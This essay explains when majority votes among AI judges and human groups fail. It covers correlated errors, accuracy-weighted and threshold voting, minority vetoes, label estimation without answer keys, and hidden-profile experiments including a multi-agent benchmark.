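Better models can have more highly correlated errors and still share fewer mistakes, because they make fewer mistakes overall. Two judges with 30% error rates and a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on 15.3% of items. Two judges with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 are both wrong on 5.5%. Voting among the better judges offers less of an advantage over a single judge, but their panel is more accurate.

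Shared errors also occur in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Why different companies are not enough

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors among the nine judges. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

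Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They presented true and false claims to 15 open-weight models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a linear probe. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

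Replacing a judge with one from another model family can increase shared errors if the new judge is less accurate. By the formula for shared errors, two judges with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.4 are both wrong on 4.6% of items. If we replace one with a judge from another family that is wrong 20% of the time and has a correlation of only 0.25 with the remaining judge, both are wrong on 5% of items, because the new judge's extra errors outweigh the benefit of the lower correlation.

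### Voting thresholds and larger patterns

The effect of correlation depends on how many correct votes a decision needs. With the same three independent voters, each right 60% of the time, at least one is right 93.6% of the time, at least two 64.8% and all three 21.6%. If they always vote alike, all three figures become 60%. Correlation therefore makes a correct decision less likely when it needs one or two correct votes and more likely when it needs three. In a simple model of equally competent and equally correlated voters, correlation makes no difference at some threshold in between, though a simple majority may still be more accurate.

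Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proved that for a jury of any size, there are probability distributions of the votes for which the accuracy of a simple majority does not depend on the correlation between pairs of votes. The effective number of votes depends only on that correlation, so it does not determine how often a majority will be right.

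Conversely, panels with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair has an error correlation of zero. In one such panel, either no models or exactly two are wrong on each question, and the four possible combinations are equally common. The majority is then right on only a quarter of the questions. In another panel, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, again in four equally common combinations, and the majority is right on three quarters. The formula gives both panels three effective votes.

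Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems. No vote can recover the correct answer to those problems. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap between the two figures is uncertain.

A panel's voting threshold, the number of approvals it requires, matters most when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, approving a faulty program may be worse than rejecting a good one. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They used half of the items to choose a threshold and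 the other half to test it.

A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. A threshold that took the costs into account but assumed independent errors reduced the loss to 52.50, and also taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.77. Most of the reduction came from considering the costs, even though the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

Li and Hai also showed that if judges' votes are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval may be a sign that the item is bad.

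### When the pattern of agreement is evidence

A method that knows when judges tend to agree can use this information. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapted a model that physicists use for interacting magnets. In an Ising model, each judge has its own tendency to vote 1 rather than 0, and each pair of judges has a coupling, which makes them more or less likely to vote 1 together. Both can differ according to the true label. The log-odds that the true label is 1 are then

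b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ,

where Jⱼ is judge j's vote and the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The weight aⱼ measures what a vote of 1 from judge j adds to the evidence, and bⱼₖ measures what it adds or removes when judges j and k both vote 1. If the couplings are the same for both true labels, every bⱼₖ is zero. The best rule is then a weighted vote whose weights allow for the overlap between judges. If the couplings differ, no set of weights on individual votes is enough.

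Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which three judges vote 0, 1 and 1. The second and third judges tend to agree when the true label is 0 and to disagree when it is 1. The majority picks 1, but the better answer is 0.

For example, suppose each judge is right 60% of the time whichever label is true, and the first judge votes independently of the others. The second and third judges both vote 1 in 35% of cases when the true label is 0, but in only 25% when it is 1, because they usually split. The votes 0, 1, 1 then have a probability of 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 if the true label is 0 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 if it is 1, so they favour 0 by about two to one. If all three judges were treated as independent, the same votes would favour 1 by three to two. When the true label is 0, the first judge is a correct minority, and the other two judges' agreement is part of the evidence that it is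 right.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method on rating search results, detecting toxic text and assessing summaries. A weighted vote that assumed independence was right 82.0%, 69.4% and 73.7% of the time. The full Ising model raised these figures to 91.2%, 79.2% and 80.1%. The simpler version, which used the same couplings for both labels, achieved most of that gain on the first two tasks and did slightly better than the full model on the third.

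These results suggest that the failed reweighting of the nine judges does not reflect a general limit. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that in some cases, methods that assume independence never improve on guessing from how common each label is, while the best rule approaches certainty as judges are added. The effective number of votes measures how much we can learn from an average of votes, and we can sometimes learn more from combinations of votes. But a rule that uses combinations has many more quantities to estimate. Ten judges form 45 pairs, each with its own coupling for each label, and the method must estimate these couplings from items whose true labels are unknown.

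### When a mixed panel beats one model

Panels whose members tend to make the same mistakes can still be very useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of four models from different companies, including Qwen3-235B itself, solved each problem separately without seeing those solutions. The method then picked the solution whose answer had the most support from the panel. Liu compared this method with self-consistency over the same 12 solutions and with a single-model verifier, which grades each solution from 0 to 10.

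On a set of 674 olympiad problems, the panel chose a correct solution 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for self-consistency and 62.2% for the verifier. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the panel scored 56.7%, self-consistency 36.7% and the verifier 30.0%. The panel chose a correct solution to every AIME problem for which at least one of the 12 solutions was correct. On GPQA's graduate science questions, it beat self-consistency by only 2.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

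Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different companies. But 0.47 is no lower than the correlation among the nine judges. By Kish's formula, four models from different companies are equivalent to only 1.66 independent votes, compared with 1.32 for four samples of one model. This difference alone seems too small to explain a 20-point gain.

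The number of possible answers helps explain this. The nine judges chose from only two or three labels, so those who were wrong often picked the same label. A competition problem can have many wrong answers, so wrong votes are more spread out and the right answer can win with fewer votes.

Liu measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. They never did on the AIME problems, but they did on 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

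On six GPQA questions, all four models gave the same answer and the grading program marked it wrong. Two of these answers were correct, but the program did not recognise their format, so it may have missed other correct answers too. The other four questions show how separately trained models can share a habit. On one chemistry question, all four models gave the energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram.

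Removing the answer options makes wrong answers more varied, which helps a correct minority win the vote, but it also means fewer models are right by luck. It does not make models better at working out the answer. When Chen put GPQA questions to models without the options, 12.7% of the questions got no correct answer from any model.

Errors can cancel more directly when the answer is a quantity, because high and low guesses can offset each other in a way that wrong labels cannot. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. In one example, two models tended to guess a person's weight too low and the third too high, so pooling their guesses brought the median closer to the true weight. On average, the median of the models' estimates beat 68% of individual estimates.

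The two panel studies also used different baselines. Liu mainly compared the panel with repeated samples from Qwen3-235B, so some of the gain came from adding models that could answer questions Qwen could not. To isolate the effect of correlation, Liu compared mixed panels with panels made of repeated samples from each member in turn, which kept average accuracy the same. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA, they ranged from 0.8 points worse to 3.6 points better.

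The nine-judge study compared its panel with the panel's best single judge, which is a harder test. Liu acknowledges that the panel's majority does not beat the strongest model either when the models differ greatly in ability.

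## When one vote carries more evidence than several

A majority's votes can be weaker evidence than a minority's even when voters make mistakes independently. A plain count weights every vote equally, but some voters are right more often than others. A voter's "yes" can also be strong evidence while its "no" is weak.

### Weighting voters by accuracy

Suppose that one of two options is right, both are equally likely beforehand, and the judges err independently. A judge who is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for an option if it is right as if it is wrong. This is the likelihood ratio of the vote. To get the odds in favour of an option, we multiply the ratios of the judges who chose it and divide by the ratios of those who chose the other. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts for

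w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the option with the larger total is more likely to be right. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Under these assumptions, no other rule is right more often.

A judge who is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a weight of 2.20. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41. If five of the weaker judges all disagree with the better one, their combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6. The better judge narrowly outweighs them, with a 54% chance of being right. Six weaker judges have a combined ratio of 11.4 and outweigh the better judge.

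In a panel of all seven, a plain majority is right 79.3% of the time and the best judge alone 90.0%. The weighted vote is right 90.1% of the time, so the six weaker judges add almost nothing. Weaker judges help more when strong judges disagree. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60%. The majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong judge alone. The weighted vote follows the strong judges when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises accuracy to 92.7%.

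A judge's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the rest of the panel. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three judges are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best judge outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow that judge alone. If the weakest judge improves to 65%, any two judges outweigh the third, and the best rule is a simple majority.

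*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies these weights to language models and extends them to questions with more than two options. It proves that the weighted vote beats every individual model unless one model has at least as much weight as all the others combined. If all the voters are equally accurate, as in the paper's example of repeated sampling from one model, the weights are equal and majority voting is best.

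That example fails when a model's competence varies between questions. The earlier model, for instance, is right 80% of the time on half of its yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the rest. With many samples, the leading answer is right when the split is close to 80–20 and wrong when it is close to 60–40, so the best rule is to choose the minority answer in the second case. No set of weights can do this, because the samples are interchangeable. Shapley and Grofman proved that, for interchangeable voters, weighted voting is the best rule only if the majority, whatever its size, is right at least as often as it is wrong.

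Accuracy weights also require an estimate of each judge's accuracy, and small tests give poor estimates. A judge that answers all 20 questions of a test correctly would get infinite weight and could never lose a vote. The nine-judge study found that even well-measured weights help little on some panels whose judges share errors.

### One report against four silences

Weighting votes by accuracy treats a judge's two possible verdicts as equally informative, which is often wrong when the task is to find a fault. Suppose five reviewers check a program independently. Each reports a fault 30% of the time if there is one and 1% of the time if there isn't. All five are equally accurate, so weighting by accuracy gives the same result as a plain majority vote.

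A report is 0.30/0.01 = 30 times as likely if the program has a fault. A silence is 0.70/0.99 = 0.71 times as likely, so it is only weak evidence that the program is sound. One report and four silences together give

30 × 0.71⁴ ≈ 7.5.

If half of all programs have a fault, the odds that this one does are now 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%. A majority vote would still release it, by four votes to one.

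The rate of false reports strongly affects how much evidence a report carries. If each reviewer reports a fault in 10% of sound programs, a report has a likelihood ratio of only 3. When one reviewer reports a fault and four do not, the odds of a fault are then 1.1 to 1, a 52% chance.

With the original rates, a majority of the five would catch only 16% of faulty programs. Acting on any single report would catch 83% of faulty programs but also stop 4.9% of sound ones. If the false-report rate were 10%, the same rule would stop 41% of sound programs.

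The lone report is stronger evidence of a fault when the four silent reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If they always do, their combined silence counts as one reviewer's silence, and the odds of a fault are 21 to 1 instead of 7.5 to 1. But if reviewers tend to raise the same false alarms, a second report adds less evidence than calculated here.

### Setting the threshold

The same arithmetic gives the number of reports that should be enough to act. Let s be the share of real faults that each reviewer reports, f the rate of false reports, and b the share of programs that have a fault. Let M be the cost of missing a fault and A the cost of a false alarm. With n equally good, independent reviewers, stopping the program has the lower expected cost when the number of reports k satisfies

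k ≥ [ln((1 − b)A / (bM)) + n ln((1 − f) / (1 − s))] / ln(s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s))).

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived the general rule in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997). Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a short proof that also covers reviewers of unequal ability, who receive different weights. For five equal reviewers, the formula gives these thresholds:

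| Real faults reported | False reports | Programs with a fault | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | Equal | 3 |
| 30% | 1% | 50% | Equal | 1 |
| 30% | 1% | 2% | Equal | 2 |
| 30% | 1% | 2% | 10 times | 1 |
| 30% | 10% | 2% | Equal | 4 |
| 99% | 70% | 50% | Equal | 5 |

A simple majority is the best rule in the first row because faulty and sound programs are equally common, both mistakes are equally bad, and the reviewers are equally good at recognising either kind of program. Unanimity is best in the last row because reviewers report a fault in most sound programs, so a reviewer's silence is stronger evidence than a report. If the formula gives a number above n, even a unanimous vote doesn't justify stopping the program.

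A large panel can need the same lead as a small one to conclude that a program is faulty. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on both kinds of program, but only 2% of programs have a fault. Reports must then outnumber silences by at least three for a fault to be more likely than not. That is four to one among five reviewers, or 52 to 49 among 101. *Are qualified majority rules special?* covers this kind of case, in which the best majority depends on the voters' ability, their number and the initial bias towards one option.

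With unequal error rates, the best threshold can stay far from one half even in a very large panel. If reviewers report 30% of real faults and 1% of false ones, about 30% of a large panel will report a faulty program and about 1% a sound one. The best threshold lies between these figures, at about 9%. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for group decisions in general, majority voting is often not the best rule once false positives and false negatives are treated separately. A quorum, which is a fixed number of votes other than half, can replace it.

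A badly chosen threshold can also give voters a reason to misreport. Under majority rule, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other four are split two to two. In the original example, two reports already make a fault almost certain, so a reviewer who found nothing would do better to vote for a fault. If all five reasoned this way, they would stop every program. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved that whenever voters share a goal and their votes count equally, any threshold other than the best one gives at least one voter an incentive to misreport. A system can avoid this by asking its reviewers only what they found and applying the threshold afterwards.

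### Judges that approve too readily

AI judges can lean heavily toward one verdict. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked all the feedback from six of the models, which provided an answer key.

Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This weakness had little effect on their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but approved the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

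If a judge approves 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones, it is about six times as likely to reject an invalid item as a valid one, but only 1.3 times as likely to approve a valid item as an invalid one. Rejections therefore deserve more weight than approvals, and a minority that rejects an item may have the stronger evidence.

Jain and colleagues tested a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges do. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. The team chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so a new task would need its own labels.

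The veto improved the estimate of each model's overall quality more clearly than it improved individual verdicts. Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to know what share of each model's feedback was valid. Majority voting misjudged that share by up to 4.8 percentage points, and the veto by up to 2.8. But in such an estimate, wrongly accepted items cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Out of 1,000 items, about 75 would be invalid. The veto would catch 23 of them, miss 52, and reject about 42 valid items. It would therefore reject about 65 items in total, so the estimated share of valid feedback would be off by only one point, although most of the rejected items would be valid.

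No voting threshold could have caught all the invalid feedback, because the 14 judges unanimously approved 26% of it. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid items, only about 4% would have gotten past all 14. The judges therefore seem to miss the same items, in addition to being lenient in general.

Judges are sometimes lenient because they make the same mistake as the model they are grading. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges on their leaderboard data and found that each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When a judge and the model it graded chose the same wrong option, the judge marked it correct. Some judges also greatly overstated the accuracy of other models from their own company. Requiring more approvals does not catch an error that every judge accepts.

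### When a single objection means little

A veto works badly if objections are common even when nothing is wrong. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied tools that look for fabricated or inaccurate references in scientific papers. In one test, they looked up 1,119 references, just over half of them bad, in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv). A database counted as confirming a reference if it returned a record with a closely matching title. They then applied three voting rules to the same lookups.

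| Rule for flagging a reference | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Flags that would be correct if 2% of references were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
| Most databases have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| No database has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The first rule flagged good references nearly as often as bad ones, so its flags carried almost no information. The databases cover different papers, so a real paper is often missing from at least one of them. A single failed lookup is much weaker evidence than a rejection by a judge in the code-feedback study, because those judges rarely rejected valid work.

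Requiring all three lookups to fail cut false alarms to about a fifteenth, but it also missed three quarters of the bad references. Many of these were real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue, or with a slightly altered title. Their titles still matched a record, so no threshold on the number of failed lookups could catch them.

A record that contradicts a reference is better evidence of an error than a missing record. If a database lists the same title with different authors, a person can compare the two entries and see the error. The team's tool, bibtex-updater, flags a reference if a source contradicts it or if no source lists it. It caught 82.0% of the bad references and flagged only 5.1% of the good ones. The team developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper bound on how well it would do on other references.

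The exact rates in the table depend on the simple title-matching program and the choice of databases. The team left out a fourth database, Semantic Scholar, because their access key failed. But AI agents that could search databases themselves showed a similar problem, as they tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. With up to five lookups per reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 3.4 times as many good references as it did without lookups.

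A missing vote can also be mistaken for an objection. A verifier that treats a broken database connection as "no record found" will flag good references. Jain and colleagues had a related problem, because 9.7% of their judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable. A rule that required ten approvals counted each missing verdict against the feedback, while the veto counted only rejections. When the team recovered most of the missing verdicts, the majority vote's largest error fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points, while the veto's results barely changed.

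### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Choosing weights and thresholds requires the judges' error rates, which are normally measured by checking their votes against known answers. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate these rates from the votes alone. Their method assumes that the judges' votes on an item are independent of one another, given its true label.

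The calculation can start by treating the majority's label for each item as a provisional answer. For each label, it estimates how common the label is and how often each judge departs from it. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, much as in the example of the five reviewers. The new probabilities give new rates, and the calculation repeats until the numbers barely change. This is the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data are hidden.

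Patterns of agreement can reveal accuracy because independent judges have only the truth in common. Suppose three judges label items as good or bad, both labels are equally common, and each judge is equally accurate on both. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Let c be twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and let a be twice a judge's accuracy minus one. For independent judges, c is the product of the two judges' values of a. Therefore

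a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so a₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, all without an answer key. The agreement rates would be identical if the judges were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so we must also assume that they are usually better than chance.

The method fails badly when judges share errors. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, while judges 2 and 3 are right 70% of the time and always vote alike. Judge 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of items, and they agree with each other on all items. The formula therefore estimates an accuracy of 100% for judges 2 and 3 and 66% for judge 1. A vote weighted by these estimates would always follow the pair and be right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for judge 1 alone. When judge 1 is a correct minority, the method counts its correct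 vote as an error. More items would not help, because the method cannot distinguish the pair's shared errors from agreement on the correct answer.

Even knowing each judge's true accuracy does not always solve the problem, as in the earlier three-judge example from Balasubramanian and colleagues. In their tests with six AI judges, weights estimated from the votes alone beat a plain majority by only one to three percentage points.

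Jain and colleagues saw how shared leniency can affect a related method. They fitted a model of the share of each system's feedback that each judge approved. If g is the true share of valid feedback, t the share of valid items that the judge approves and r the share of invalid items that it rejects, the expected approval rate is

gt + (1 − g)(1 − r).

High approval can mean either that the feedback is good or that the judge is lenient. Without human labels, the fitted model tended to overestimate feedback quality, and its largest error was 15.8 points, worse than the majority vote. With human labels for the feedback of just one system, the model matched the best voting rule. With labels for five, its largest error on the remaining system averaged 1.2 points.

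Newer methods make better use of the votes but face a similar limit. *AGORA* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge's ratings are and needs several times fewer items than Dawid and Skene's method to reach the same accuracy, but it inherits any bias that all the judges share. *CARE* (2026) tries to separate true quality from other influences on the judges' scores, such as a shared tendency to reward long answers. This works without an answer key under certain mathematical conditions, but the scores alone may not show whether those conditions hold.

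Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting rule before applying it to new items. They trained a program to choose among a plain majority, a requirement for 75% agreement and two rules designed for particular kinds of shared error. The program chose the plain majority for all eight new sets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples from each.

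## When no voter holds all the evidence

In the example of the crashing program, one reviewer had found enough evidence to reach the right verdict but was outvoted. Sometimes no voter has enough evidence, because the facts that point to the right answer are scattered among the voters and each voter's share points to a wrong answer. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile.

### Why counting votes cannot solve a hidden profile

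Suppose a three-member panel must choose between A and B. Four points favour A and three favour B, all equally strong. Every member knows all three points for B and the same one point for A. Each member also knows one more point for A that the other two do not.

| | Points for A | Points for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | B |
| Member 2 | a₁, a₃ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | B |
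| Member 3 | a₁, a₄ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | B |
| All facts together | a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | A |

Each member weighs three points against two and votes for B. The vote is unanimous, although the facts favour A by four to three.

No way of counting these votes can correct the mistake. If only a₁ and a₂ existed and all three members knew both, B would be the better option, and each member would again weigh three points against two and vote for B. The votes would be the same in both cases but the correct answers would differ, so no threshold or set of weights can be right for both. Asking the members how confident they are would not help, because every member would report the same narrow lead for B in both cases.

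In this case no vote is correct, so coverage is zero and, unlike with a correct minority, there is no right vote to find. The panel has only minority evidence, split into three pieces.

The error comes from counting the shared facts more than once. Suppose A and B are equally likely at first and each point doubles the odds of its option. Each member then thinks B is twice as likely as A. Multiplying the three opinions together, as if they were independent, gives odds of 8 to 1 for B. But this counts the four shared points, which favour B by 4 to 1, three times. Dividing by 4 twice removes the extra copies and leaves odds of 2 to 1 for A, which is the right answer. This correction requires knowing how much of the evidence the members share, which cannot be determined from the votes.

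### Discussion that repeats what everyone knows

An obvious remedy is to let the members talk. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this by having groups of four university students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's full profile had 16 items. Candidate A had eight positive, four negative and four neutral items, while B and C each had four positive, four negative and eight neutral items.

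In some groups, every student read the full profiles. In a second set, each student read all of A's negative items but only two of the positive ones, a different two for each student. Each also read all four of B's positive items but only one of the negative ones. Together, the four students still had the complete profiles. In a third set, two students read descriptions that favoured B and the other two read descriptions that favoured C, because Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to draw out more facts. They warned all the students that other members might have different information.

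| What the students read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial profiles favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial profiles, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion mostly strengthened whatever preference the group started with. When the partial profiles favoured B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Splitting the early support between B and C did not help A. Seven groups with partial profiles chose A, and each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

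A vote before the discussion would have produced nearly the same decisions. One candidate led at the start in 47 of the 56 groups, and that candidate won in 43 of those 47. Candidate A was "best" only in the sense that the facts favoured A, and a third of the students with full profiles initially preferred someone else.

Stasser and Titus attribute the result to the way facts enter a conversation. The more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to mention it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, both tendencies favour the wrong option. Consistent with this account, students with partial profiles recalled more of the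 winner's good points after discussion than before, but no more of the bad points, most of which only one member had read.

Many later experiments found the same thing, and Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the quality of a group's decisions and how many of the facts known to only one member came up. The correlation with the share of the discussion spent on such facts was weaker, at 0.25. These correlations don't establish causation, since a careful group might both share more and reason better. But they suggest that whether a fact comes up at all matters more than how much of the conversation it takes up.

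### When people have every fact and still choose wrongly

Sharing every fact does not guarantee the right choice. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010), people worked alone, without discussion, and chose among three applicants for a professorship using three lists of facts. Some read one list, which favoured the wrong applicant, and stated a preference before they received the other two. Only 25% of them chose the best applicant. Others received all three lists at once, without stating a first preference, and 78% of them chose correctly. The two conditions had only 16 and 18 people, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

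Faulmüller and colleagues call this the individual preference effect. They suggest that people check a fact more closely when it contradicts what they already believe, so they find more faults in it. In an earlier experiment, participants read a transcript of an invented discussion that contained every fact, and 58% of those who started with a wrong preference kept it. They kept it just as often when the other speakers' facts favoured a different applicant, so they were not simply following the group.

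Real groups of three did even worse, and only one in 15 found the best applicant. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact without loss. This estimate is consistent with groups in which one member who is right can convince the other two. If each member is right 25% of the time, all three are wrong in 42% of groups (0.75³). If they voted instead, the majority would fail to choose the best applicant 84% of the time.

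Groups can decide better when their members disagree at the start. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked students which of four pilots an airline should hire, then used their answers to form groups of three. When all three members preferred the same wrong pilot, 7% of the groups chose the best one. When the members disagreed but were all wrong, 26% did. When one member preferred the best pilot, 62% did. All 19 groups with complete information chose correctly.

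Groups that disagreed also talked longer, 26 minutes on average against 15, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit, but they tried to create disagreement through the descriptions, which did not always produce the intended preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues sorted people by the preferences they actually had, so the assignment was not fully random. The benefit of disagreement among members who were all wrong was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

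The clear case of discussion beating a vote is a three-person group in which only one member supports the best pilot at first. That member would lose a vote 2 to 1 or end up in a three-way tie, yet most of these groups chose the best pilot.

The order of the discussion matters too. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved a hidden profile 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that began with their preferences.

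### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests language models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four leaders know that a mudslide has blocked the trails. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the village should drive to North Hill.

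In the earlier example, each private fact supported the right option on its own. Here the private facts matter only in pairs. A high river is no reason to avoid the bridge unless more water is coming, so a leader who knows only one of the two facts would not object.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from experiments on people. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 more candidates, under instructions to make every private fact necessary. The team then tested each candidate on GPT-4.1 agents playing the group's members. In ten sessions every agent had all the facts, and in another ten the facts were scattered among the agents. The team kept the 57 candidates on which the agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with scattered ones.

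The team filtered the generated tasks with a single model, GPT-4.1. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 usually agreed with the intended answer, so a model that interprets the story in another reasonable way is marked wrong. The tasks also had to mislead GPT-4.1 in particular. Because the team kept only hidden profiles, the benchmark cannot show how often real panels face them. But the filter used only votes from before any discussion, so it did not select tasks on which discussion fails.

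The main experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. Agents took turns speaking, one or two sentences at a time, and did not know that their information differed. After discussion, agents who each held only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that solved the tasks well alone did not reliably do well in groups, and the GPT-5 models did little better in groups than smaller ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini.

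To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent share all its facts in the first round. On a sample of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore use the facts once they were shared, whereas most people in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment kept a wrong first preference even with every fact in front of them. One possible reason for the difference is that the prompt for each agent's final vote included the discussion but not the agent's own earlier vote.

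Milder measures helped less. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds of discussion and 13.3% after 20. Telling them that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

### Group size and human groups

Li and colleagues also varied the number of GPT-4.1 agents, writing new tasks for groups of more than four.

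| Agents | Tasks | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
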